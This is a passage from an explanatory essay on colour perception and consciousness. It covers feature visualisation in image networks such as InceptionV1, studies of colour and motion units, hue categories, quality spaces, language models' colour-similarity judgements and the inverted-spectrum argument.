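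An illusionist can reply that if the robot has the same reasons for its claims as people have for theirs, people have no better grounds for saying they have something it lacks. The dualist has to answer that people have a reason the robot lacks, which is their direct awareness of their experiences, but the robot would claim that awareness too. This challenges dualism but doesn't show that the robot and a person are alike, since the robot's few codes are much simpler than anything in a human brain.

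The robot example also doesn't explain why many people can accept that tomatoes are not really coloured, but very few can accept that their own experiences have no felt qualities. Chalmers calls this the resistance problem, adapting a question raised by François Kammerer. Kammerer suggests that people understand an illusion as a state that affects them just as the real thing would. By that standard, an illusion of pain would have to hurt, so it would be pain. Chalmers agrees that this explains some of the resistance, but points out that people are just as unwilling to accept the statement that they have no conscious experiences, which does not mention illusions. The robot might not resist in this way, because nothing in its design so far would stop it from believing its manual if it read there that code A is only a label for a calculation.

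## Pictures of what network units respond to, 2009 to the present

The robot with sealed colour codes was imaginary, but engineers have built many networks that calculate with colours, and anyone with a copy of one can read every number inside it. Finding out what those numbers stand for is harder. Since 2009, researchers have used feature visualisation, which involves making an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network, to see what that part responds to. Many of these images are brightly coloured and easy to mistake for views of how the world looks to the network.

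### Layers, filters and units

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers, here between 0 and 1, for its amounts of red, green and blue (R, G and B). A convolutional network is an artificial neural network for images that applies the same small filters, each a set of weights, at every position. At each position, it multiplies the nearby numbers by a filter's weights, adds up the results and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The next layer applies its own filters to these totals, so later layers draw on larger parts of the image.

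A unit is one element of the network, and its output for a given image is a number called its activation. Researchers often treat a whole filter as one unit and average its outputs over all positions. The last layer gives a score to each category, such as "tabby cat". To train the network, engineers run it on labelled photographs and have a program adjust the weights slightly to reduce its errors. They do not decide what the units in earlier layers respond to. In *Learned Features*, Molnar contrasts this with older image classifiers, for which engineers had to design features such as edge detectors themselves.

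Much of the research on feature visualisation uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which learned to classify photographs from a large collection called ImageNet.

### From noise to a picture

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2009. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
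2. Calculate how the unit's activation would change if each number in each pixel rose slightly. Together, these rates of change are the gradient.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat many times.

For example, suppose the image is a single pixel and a unit's activation is 2R − G − B. This simple opponent signal is zero for any shade of grey. A rise in R increases the activation by twice as much, and a rise in G or B lowers it by an amount equal to the rise, so the gradient is (2, −1, −1). Each step adds 0.1 times the gradient to the pixel.

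| Step | R | G | B | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (grey) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 (pure red) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

At the third step R would reach 1.1, but pixel values cannot go above 1, so it stops at 1. After the fifth step the pixel cannot change any further, so the feature visualisation of this unit is a pure red pixel.

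### A red picture and the number 2

The pixel looks red to the viewer, while the unit holds only the number 2. The picture has a colour because the method changes pixels, and a screen turns pixels into light that affects human cones. If an engineer connected the screen's red channel to its blue elements, the same pixel would look blue, and the unit's activation would still be 2. Mary could run the procedure in her black-and-white room and learn that (1, 0, 0) activates the unit most, without finding out what red looks like.

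The picture shows what activates the unit. It is not evidence about whether the network has experience, because the procedure would produce the same picture in either case.

The colours in these pictures sometimes stand for something else. Feichtenhofer and colleagues (2018) studied a video network that receives appearance and motion as separate inputs. One of its units responded most to coloured blobs in the appearance input and to moving circular objects in the motion input. To print the motion in a sample clip, the researchers used the red channel for horizontal movement, the green channel for vertical movement and the blue channel for speed. These colours are a printing convention, so they give no reason to think that the network experiences movement as colour.

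A picture of what activates a unit most also leaves out how the unit responds to everything else. The unit in the example has an activation of 1 for both yellow (1, 1, 0) and magenta (1, 0, 1), so its activation alone cannot distinguish them. A single cone has the same limitation. A network can tell yellow from magenta only by combining this unit with others.

### Making the result look like an image

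When the image has thousands of pixels, the method tends to produce noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares ways to prevent this. One is to blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also removes real edges. Another is to shift, turn or resize the image slightly at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. A third is to use a second network, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

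The method also affects the colours. In photographs, a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues described each pixel by three quantities that vary independently and adjusted those instead. This changes the direction of each step, though not which images activate the unit most. If there are several peaks in activation, the process may end at a different one. The exact shade in a published picture is therefore weak evidence about which colour the unit responds to most.

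Finding photographs that strongly activate a unit is simpler than generating pictures, but a photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and a nose, so it does not show which of them matters. The generated picture for one unit in the middle of InceptionV1 looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several pictures at once, with an added term that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes but still had fur. Photographs confirmed that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur, and a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated it.

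### The first five layers of InceptionV1

In 2020, Olah and other researchers sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, using feature visualisations, photographs and the weights between layers.

| Layer | Some of the things its units respond to |
|---|---|
| First (conv2d0) | Edges; contrasts between two colours |
| Second (conv2d1) | Edges, largely regardless of exact position or which side is darker; colour contrasts, with more tolerance for such changes |
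| Third (conv2d2) | Lines, corners and tiny curves; textures; one colour surrounded by another |
| Fourth (mixed3a) | Curves, small circles and triangles; the absence of colour |
| Fifth (mixed3b) | Boundaries of objects, spirals, partings in fur and very small heads; one colour surrounded by another |

According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the filters in the network's first layer detect either lines or contrasting colours. The colour units typically compare nearly opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. They resemble the opponent cells of the visual system, but they compare pixel values rather than cone responses.

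Later layers use these early colour signals in new ways. The fourth layer has units that respond to black-and-white parts of an image, and almost all their large weights are negative and connect them to colour units. As a simplified example, suppose such a unit's activation is 1 minus the activations of three colour units. Its activation is 1 when all three are at 0, and falls to 0.2 if one of them rises to 0.8.

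Boundary units in the fifth layer combine several cues. One cue comes from units in the fourth layer that respond to a fine pattern beside a coarse one, as when a furry animal stands in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that this contrast appeared in all of the varied pictures researchers made for those units. Another cue is a change of colour, and it usually doesn't matter which colour is on which side. A boundary unit could therefore respond to a border between red and green without carrying any information about which side is red. The patient M.S. could likewise detect borders between colours without seeing the colours.

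### Whether colour comes in the middle

Colour contrast is present from the first of InceptionV1's twelve main layers, so the network does not fit the claim that colour is a mid-pipeline feature, if that claim means colour first appears in the middle. The next few layers make colour signals less dependent on exact position, compare colour with its absence, and combine it with texture and shape.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found that features for particular colours still appear in the ninth layer. Each of the later layers applies filters of several sizes in parallel. Features for colours drew heavily on filters that cover a single position, while features for animal parts drew more on filters that cover a five-by-five grid of positions. This makes sense because recognising an ear, unlike recognising a colour, depends on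 how its parts are arranged.

The intermediate-level hypothesis is about which stage of processing matches experience. InceptionV1 cannot test it, because the network isn't known to have any experience. It is evidence only about where useful colour signals arise in a system that learns to recognise objects. That evidence is rough, because many of the unit families were grouped for convenience and some units were examined for only a few minutes. The pictures also cannot show whether a unit would respond the same way to a surface under different lighting. Questions like that require measuring responses to controlled images, as *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) did for colour tuning.

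### Whether the pictures help people

Some units respond to several unrelated things. For one unit in the tenth layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues obtained pictures of cats, foxes and cars. A single picture of what such a unit responds to would be misleading, and even a full set would not explain what cats, foxes and cars have in common, if anything.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well feature visualisations help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants looked at reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations, compared with 50% for guessing, and 92% of the time when the reference images were ordinary photographs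 that strongly activated the unit. They also answered almost four seconds faster on average with the photographs. Participants who knew about such networks did no better than those who did not.

This task may have favoured photographs, because participants had to match them with other photographs. Feature visualisation is supposed to be better at showing what causes a unit to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore used a different task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy would activate the unit more. For example, if the unit responds to dogs' eyes, the copy with the tail covered should activate it more than the copy with the eyes covered.

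| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 68% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |

People got 60% right without any reference images, perhaps by assuming that the main object in the photograph mattered most. Feature visualisations added about eight percentage points, and photographs did nearly as well. The visualisations contain information about what activates a unit, but these experiments found no sign that people learn more from them than from well-chosen photographs.

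### Networks altered to give misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that its pictures had nothing to do with how it classified photographs. They started with two units in the last layer, one for feathers (F) and one for doughnuts (D), and trained a detector (E) that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They then wired these into a new unit, A. In simplified form, with any negative result replaced by zero:

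B = D − 100 × E

C = F − 100 × (1 − E)

A = B + C

For a photograph of feathers, E is 1. If F is 5 and D is 1, then B is 0 and C is 5, so A is 5, the same as F. Feature visualisation starts from noise, for which E is 0. Then C is 0 and A is the same as D, so the method produces a picture of a doughnut. The researchers could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer in a similar way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

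Few people would build such a network, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an ordinary InceptionV1. If a picture made for the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In about the first two thirds of the layers, the activations caused by such pictures were no more like those for photographs of the same category than the activations for photographs of other categories were. They became more similar only in the last third.

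The underlying problem is that two units can have their highest and lowest activations for the same images but respond differently to others. Suppose a second unit cubes the activation of the first example and divides the result by 4. Both units reach their maximum of 2 at pure red and their minimum of −2 at cyan (0, 1, 1), so feature visualisation gives the same pictures for both. But for yellow the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0.25. Geirhos and colleagues proved a much stronger result. For neural networks in general, knowing which images give the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee being able to predict whether the activation for another image will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

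These results matter less for the first layer, where colour contrast appears. A first-layer filter acts directly on the pixels, so researchers can read its weights instead of relying on a picture. In the one-pixel example, the weights 2, −1 and −1 fully describe how the unit responds. A misleading picture would be hard to detect in the later layers, where researchers cannot read a unit's function from its weights so easily.

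### Combinations of units

Much recent work interprets combinations of units, because a network may represent more features than it has units. Suppose that a colour contrast gives two units activations of 3 and 4, and an edge gives them 3 and 0. On its own, the first unit seems to respond to two unrelated things, but the activations of both units together distinguish the two.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find such combinations. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by adding together only a few features at a time from a large set. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same five early layers. One second-layer unit had not fitted into any of the families. The autoencoder split its activity into features for gradients of brightness, contrasts of colour and certain kinds of edge. Some of the network's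 early response to colour was therefore hidden in units that seemed to have no clear function.

Gorton still made feature visualisations, but also collected photographs from ten levels of activation, from weakest to strongest, which reduces the risk of judging a feature by its extremes. The features depend on the autoencoder's settings. One feature responded to curves in two different directions. When Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at a time, that feature weakened and separate features for the two directions grew stronger.

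Researchers have since extended the method beyond InceptionV1. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) covers networks that generate images and networks that combine images with text, and uses the features to steer an image generator's output. Changing a feature and observing the effect tests its role better than a set of similar-looking photographs does, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work.

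It remains difficult to measure whether people can understand the features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. One model takes captions for small patches of five images, along with how strongly each patch activates a feature, and generates a description of what the feature responds to. A model then uses this description to predict the activations for ten other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The researchers checked this score in a study with human participants. They found that the usual measures of how interpretable features are did not correlate with the score or with one another. The score is also limited for colour because it relies on captions. If the captions only say "red", a feature that responds to one exact shade of red would be hard to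 distinguish from a feature for red in general.

### Images that drive brain cells

Researchers cannot calculate a gradient for a brain cell directly, because they do not have its weights. But they can record how the cell responds to many images, train a network to predict those responses, and apply feature visualisation to the network. Showing the resulting image to the animal and checking whether the cell responds as predicted makes the method more convincing than a picture alone.

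Two groups published such experiments in 2019. Edgar Walker and colleagues studied V1 in mice, and many of the images they obtained were more complex than the striped patterns textbooks describe as ideal for V1 cells. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a later study using the same method, in which researchers recorded thousands of V1 cells while mice looked at 5,100 photographs.

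Pouya Bashivan and colleagues made synthetic images that could make V4 cells in three macaques fire more strongly than natural images did. This was evidence that their model had captured something real about the cells. But we can learn little about colour from this, even though V4 is important for colour vision, because the 640 natural-looking images in the data were grey-scale, as *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* notes.

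More recent work on V4 includes colour. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that most strongly drive macaque V4 cells contain curved contours, textures and particular combinations of colours. For many cells, the images that most reduced activity were equally orderly but had different contours, textures or colours. Similarly, in the one-pixel example, red raises the unit's activation above zero and cyan lowers it below zero.

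A synthetic image for a brain cell has some of the same limitations as one for a network. It shows one extreme of the cell's activity, and it depends on the model that predicts the cell's responses. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* addresses the first limitation by making images for several levels of activity in V1 cells. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* avoids the second by using no model of the cell. Instead, a program shows a macaque a series of images, measures how fast a chosen cell fires after each one, and uses those rates to generate the next series. The method is limited to images its generator can produce, so the researchers ran two different generators side by side and compared them.

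The method gives the same kind of picture for a macaque, which presumably has visual experience, as for InceptionV1, which probably has none. The picture for a V4 cell does not show what the monkey sees when that cell is active, any more than the red pixel shows what a network sees. The electrode studies in people were more informative about experience because the patients could report seeing a blue-purple colour.

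### Comparisons with psychedelic imagery

In 2015, engineers at Google released Deep Dream, a version of the method that starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever in it a whole layer already responds to. Clouds turn into animals, and surfaces fill with eyes and swirling patterns. Many people thought the results looked like hallucinations. In 2017, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used Deep Dream to alter scenes in virtual reality. Participants' descriptions resembled those of people who had taken psychedelic drugs in several respects, including the patterns they saw.

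In a research project at the University of Tartu, *Comparing Psychedelic Visualizations with Convolutional Neural Networks’ Feature Visualizations*, Lüübek (2023) asked people who had taken psychedelics to rate pictures of what network units respond to. They used a scale from 1 to 10 for how closely the pictures matched what one might see on the drugs. The pictures came from two networks, one that predicts activity in the primate visual system relatively well and one that predicts it poorly. The 31 participants in the analysis gave the first network's pictures an average rating of 5.3 and the second's 4.5.

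Lüübek suggests that pictures may look more psychedelic when the network is a better model of the brain. This is hard to judge from only two networks, especially as they also differ in size and design, and either difference could have affected how their pictures look. Contrary to Lüübek's expectation, people with more intense drug experiences did not give higher ratings (the correlation was 0.03). Ratings did correlate with some details of what people remembered seeing, such as geometric shapes and distorted objects. Vivid colours and contrasts seemed to matter less. The project tested many such correlations without correcting for their number, so some of them may be due to chance.

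Any resemblance may arise because the drugs and the method both strengthen patterns that a visual system already tends to detect, whatever is in front of it. But the participants compared a picture they saw on a screen with a hallucination they remembered. Both were human experiences, so even a perfect match would not be evidence that the network had hallucinated or seen anything.

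## Colour and motion inside trained networks, and whether similar structure means similar experience, 2017 to the present

Feature visualisation shows only what activates a unit most, so researchers also show networks controlled images and measure the responses, much as physiologists test cells. These experiments have examined which units depend on colour, whether networks sort hues into categories, and how a network can estimate motion. Other researchers have compared people's judgements of colour similarity with those of language models, and some match closely. It is much harder to say whether a close match is evidence of similar experience.

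### Which units depend on colour

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk tested networks trained to classify photographs, chiefly VGG-19. They showed it thousands of photographs in colour and then in grey. They measured each unit's colour sensitivity by subtracting its average activation for the grey versions from its average for the colour ones. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if this score, ignoring its sign, was more than twice the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the scores in its layer.

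About 7.1% of the units in every layer passed this test. The even spread is weak evidence of how much each layer uses colour, because the threshold depends on the layer's own scores. If every score in a layer halved, the same units would pass. The scores themselves are more informative, and they fell in deeper layers, while units there became more selective for particular kinds of object. But a unit that responds to colour can still get a low score. If its activation rises for red objects and falls equally for blue ones, the two effects cancel in the average.

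Engilberge and colleagues then showed the network plain images in 100 hues. Most of the colour-sensitive units responded most strongly to one or two hues. One responded to both red and green, and another to almost everything except one hue. Some did not respond to plain colour, presumably because they also needed a shape or texture. A unit in a late layer responded most strongly to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most were of yellow buses. The researchers chose not to use feature visualisation because its pictures were a poor guide to these measured responses.

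The yellow-bus unit combines colour with shape. JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu found in 2021 that early layers coded colour and shape almost separately, while later layers increasingly coded them together. With joint coding, changing an object from red to green alters the activations differently for a cup than for a bus, whereas with separate coding the change is the same for both.

### Hue categories in a network that never learned colour names

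People divide the continuous range of hues into categories such as green and blue. They may do so because they need to talk about colours, though infants who cannot yet talk and some animals also seem to group hues. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only to name objects would also group hues.

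The researchers kept most of the network fixed and replaced its last layer with one that learned to sort pictures of a coloured word into four to nine classes. The training examples for each class came from only a narrow band of hues. They then tested every hue to find where the network's answers switched from one class to the next, moved the training bands slightly, and repeated the process many times.

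Suppose the network learns one class from hues around 20 degrees on the hue circle and another from hues around 60 degrees. If it has no categories, its answers should switch at about 40 degrees. If the training hues move to 30 and 70, the switch should move to about 50. If the switch stays at 40, the network probably treats the hues on either side as two groups.

The researchers counted about seven borders, most of which stayed in roughly the same place when the training hues changed. The pattern was closer to a simulation with fixed categories than to one in which borders moved with the training hues (74% overlap against 48%). A second method measured how quickly the network could learn to treat two hues as the same. It put the borders in nearly the same places, except between green and turquoise. Ten people who did a comparable matching task had similar categories, which were narrow between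 red and yellow and broadest in green.

The network also used these colour categories when the researchers trained it to recognise coloured drawings of 14 kinds of object, two in each category. It used colour to distinguish objects in different categories and shape to distinguish the two in the same category.

Learning to recognise objects seems to matter. When de Vries and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones, it developed some stable borders, but they were unlike human ones. Humans still influenced the object-trained network. People chose the 1,000 kinds of object it learned to name, and cameras record three numbers per pixel because human eyes have three types of cone.

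The colours in the photographs may also explain part of the result, since clustering those colours alone gave some of the same borders. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) also supports this idea. Its model learns to represent each colour in natural scenes with as few components as possible, and is not a network trained on objects. With six components available, the model's directions in colour space lined up with the pure red, green, blue and yellow of Ewald Hering's theory. The opponent cells in the thalamus do not line up with these hues, so the special status of the pure hues may come from the colours of the scenes people see.

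Words could still sharpen colour categories that begin in vision. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes 16 networks, built to resemble connected areas of the brain, that learned shades of blue and green along with spoken words. But the input already contained the two groups, since two shades of the same colour shared 22.8% of their active neurons, while a blue and a green shared 5%. Such networks can help test what words add to colour categories but cannot show how the categories began.

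### Grey pictures before coloured ones

Newborn babies see little colour, and Marin Vogelsang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this may help them learn to recognise things without relying on colour. They tested children who had been born with cataracts and gained sight years later through surgery. These children had much more trouble than others recognising things in grey pictures. The researchers also trained networks on grey pictures first and coloured ones later. These networks coped better with a loss of colour than networks trained on coloured pictures throughout, which had apparently come to rely on colour.

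*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that such children's sensitivity to colour is normal within days of surgery. They therefore skip most of the period of poor vision other infants go through. They also have difficulty recognising faces and judging the overall motion of a pattern, as simulations that begin with high-quality images would predict. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, likewise found that blurred pictures early in training helped a network learn categories.

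The children had missed years of all vision, not only a few months of grey vision, so their difficulties could have other causes. The networks can isolate the effect of training order, but they are much simpler than a child. Together, the two kinds of evidence make the explanation plausible but do not confirm it.

### A network that estimates motion

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a small network called MotionNet to estimate movement. They cut patches from 200 grey photographs and moved each patch across six frames, in one of eight directions and at one of eight speeds. Guessing among the 64 possible answers would be right 1.56% of the time. MotionNet was right about 80% of the time on new sequences and about 50% on clips showing the view from a car in a busy city.

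The network has a layer of filters, which the researchers compare to V1, and a layer of 64 output units, which they compare to MT. Each output unit prefers one direction and speed because the training required it to, so this similarity to MT is expected. The units' responses to patterns that were not in the training data are better evidence that the network resembles the brain. When two sets of moving stripes overlapped, the filter units responded to the motion of each set, while the output units responded to the motion of the whole pattern. V1 and MT cells in monkeys differ in the same way.

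MotionNet also made some of the same mistakes as people. The stripes on a turning barber's pole move sideways but seem to climb. In the middle of the pole, the network's filter units signalled motion at right angles to the stripes, as expected from the aperture problem. At the edges, some units signalled motion parallel to the stripes, and the output units combined these signals into an estimate of upward motion.

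Other features of the network came from the photographs. In mice, more V1 cells prefer horizontal and vertical motion than diagonal motion, perhaps because animals walk along the ground and things fall. MotionNet developed the same preference, although its training images had moved in every direction equally often. When Rideaux and Welchman rotated the photographs by 45 degrees and trained new networks on them, the new networks preferred diagonal motion. Networks trained on round dots had neither preference. The preference for horizontal and vertical motion therefore probably came from the many horizontal and vertical edges in still photographs.

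People tend to underestimate the speed of faint patterns, and so did MotionNet. Rideaux and Welchman's explanation is that low contrast is a sign of low speed, because neighbouring parts of a scene tend to look alike and a fast movement therefore brings more variety into view than a slow one. A common alternative is that the brain assumes a low speed when its evidence is poor because most things move slowly, but slow and fast movements were equally common in MotionNet's training. The researchers also tested eight people with faint stripes and with stripes whose speed varied around a steady average. Both are harder to judge than ordinary stripes, but only the faint ones have low contrast. The results favoured the explanation based on contrast.

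*Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* describes a network that learned to predict the next frames of a video. The researchers gave it 20 copies of the "rotating snakes" picture, a still image in which people see discs turn. In the frames the network predicted, the discs had rotated slightly. This happened only after training on about 400,000 frames, more than the network needed to predict the turning of a real propeller.

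These experiments help explain why a system that calculates motion would make the same errors as people. Someone watching a barber's pole sees the stripes climb. MotionNet produces a wrong estimate of their direction, but the experiment does not test whether anything looks to MotionNet as if it were moving.

### Making a map of colour experiences

A quality space is a map of experiences in which distance stands for how different they seem. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe several ways to make one. People can rate how similar two colours are, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange samples so that similar ones are close together. The answers go into a table with a distance for every pair. For example, someone might give these answers about four hues:

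| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Green | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |

A program then looks for points whose distances match the table, using as few dimensions as possible. No arrangement along a line fits these numbers, but the corners of a square with sides of length 1 do, because its diagonals are about 1.4 long. The hues lie around the square in the order red, yellow, green, blue, although nobody asked the person to order them. A map of all colours needs three dimensions, for hue, saturation and brightness.

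Researchers disagree about whether a map of this kind can represent similarity. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's judgements of similarity don't follow the rules of distance. For example, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people may find A more like B than B is like A.

People can also judge how similar colours are without comparing their own experiences. Fleming and Shea define a quality space by how similar experiences are, and use judgements about samples as evidence. Mary could fill in the table above perfectly without leaving her black-and-white room, since Jackson granted that lectures could teach her how similar colours are. She would be relying on those lectures, not on colour experiences of her own.

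### Colour similarities from language models

Large language models learn mainly from text, so their position is somewhat like Mary's. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI models to rate the similarity of 14 colours, and compared the answers with published human ratings. They gave each colour as a hex code, the computer code for its amounts of red, green and blue, and included three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A map made from its ratings of a slightly larger set of colours showed the familiar colour wheel.

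The human colour ratings were already in the scientific literature, so they might have been in a model's training data. This cannot explain all the results, because Marjieh and colleagues collected new ratings for musical pitch and found a correlation of 0.92. GPT-4 was also trained on images, but its advantage over earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, so the researchers thought better training on text was the more likely cause of that advantage.

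They also asked people and models to name 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for dark and light blue, and GPT-4 used both. It was less reliable with other names. For example, "turquoise" was its most frequent name for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

Two maps can correlate highly because both place reds far from greens, even if the individual reds don't match. Researchers can check whether individual colours match by aligning the maps without using colour names. Suppose a person puts red and orange 1 apart, orange and green 3 apart, and red and green 4 apart. A model's map has three unnamed points, with X and Y 4 apart, Y and Z 1 apart, and X and Z 3 apart. Y and Z must be red and orange, because they are the only pair 1 apart. That makes X green, and since Y is 4 from X, Y is red and Z is orange. Swapping Y and Z would make two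 of the distances wrong by 1 each.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did this with 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). Their program searched for the pairing that made the squared differences between the two sets of distances as small as possible, allowing a colour to be partly paired with several others. Because each search could get stuck on a poor solution, the program ran 500 and kept the one with the smallest mismatch. The researchers used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count how many it had paired correctly. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision.

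| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours correctly paired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Random pairing | | 1.1% |

RGB here means the distance between two colours' amounts of red, green and blue. LAB means their distance in a standard colour space where distances roughly match visible differences. GPT-4 did far better than either measure, so it had not simply applied one of these formulas to the hex codes. GPT-3.5 paired few colours exactly but often paired a colour with a similar one.

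Kawakita and colleagues also aligned the typical ratings with those of 257 people with red–green colour blindness, and only 7.5% of the colours matched. If the rate of matching measured how similar two minds' experiences are, GPT-4's experience of colour would be closer to typical human experience than a colour-blind person's is. It is more reasonable to conclude that GPT-4 learned how people with typical vision judge colours. The researchers said it was unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do, because they had only its answers.

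### Inside the language models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined activations in six smaller models, five of them trained only on text. The models read thousands of descriptions of colours, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". At each layer, the researchers measured how similar the activations were for every pair of descriptions, and compared this pattern with distances in LAB. The scores were only between 0 and 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. For the descriptions in everyday English, they peaked in early or middle layers and fell towards the output. The patterns for different languages matched each other better than they matched LAB, with scores from 0.15 to 0.7.

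Loyola and colleagues conclude that these models learn a structure for colour language, partly shared between languages, rather than the structure of colour perception. Their results contrast strikingly with GPT-4's answers, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and because a description such as "garden's darkest night" gives much less information about a colour than a hex code does. LAB is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, as its 4.3% rate in the alignment experiment suggests, so a model that matches LAB poorly may still match people reasonably well.

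Although the match was weak, the models did have useful information about colour. At the layers where the match with LAB was best, a simple classifier could sort colours from the activations with up to 96.7% accuracy. This peak in the match is hard to connect with the intermediate-level hypothesis about experience, because the layers of a language model turn words into predictions of further words and have no clear counterpart to the stages between the eye and the recognition of objects.

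Models that learn from captioned pictures do not necessarily match people well either. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 of them on the colours that go with 100 words. Many fell well short of the human standard, and the choice of training data made a large difference. The range of colours a model associated with a word also tended to differ from the range people agreed on. The three studies of models' colour knowledge that report answers or associations all indicate that training can supply much of the human pattern, but how much depends heavily on the model and the task.

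### Four hues that can change places

Even a perfect match between two people's maps of colour similarity might not mean that colours look the same to them. In the inverted-spectrum argument, which goes back to Locke's example of the violet and the marigold, one person's colour experiences are systematically swapped relative to another's, but both use the same words and make the same judgements. If such a swap were possible between physically identical people, physicalism would be false. Even if it required a physical difference between them, its possibility would mean that similarity judgements do not settle how colours look.

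The four equally spaced hues show how this could work. Ann and Ben both call tomatoes red and the sky blue, but Ben's experiences are one step further round the square:

| Object | Ann's experience | Ben's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Red | Yellow |
| Lemon | Yellow | Green |
| Leaf | Green | Blue |
| Sky | Blue | Red |

For both Ann and Ben, the tomato and the lemon are 1 apart, and the tomato and the leaf are 1.4 apart. All the other distances also match, so asking them about similarity would not reveal the difference. There are 24 ways to assign the four hues to the four objects, and eight of them, including Ann's, give the same distances. If a program aligned Ann's map with Ben's, all eight would fit equally well.

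Now suppose that red and blue are 1.3 apart and the other distances stay as they were. Ann puts the tomato and the sky 1.3 apart, but Ben experiences them as yellow and red, which are only 1 apart, so their judgements differ. The only swap that still preserves every distance exchanges red with blue and yellow with green. If red and yellow are also 1.1 apart, that swap fails too, because it would turn them into blue and green, which are 1 apart. Any relabelling would then change at least one distance.

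Real colours seem to have asymmetries like these. C. L. Hardin pointed out that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between yellow and green. Dark yellow looks brown, which seems like a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. The success of alignment without colour names is further evidence, because the program might easily have produced a rotated or mirrored version of the map if human colour space were highly symmetrical.

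However, asymmetry rules out only inversions in which the familiar colours trade places without a change in judgements. It does not rule out a person whose colour experiences have entirely different qualities, unknown to other people, with the same distances between them, or a zombie that gives the same ratings and experiences nothing.

### Whether relations are enough

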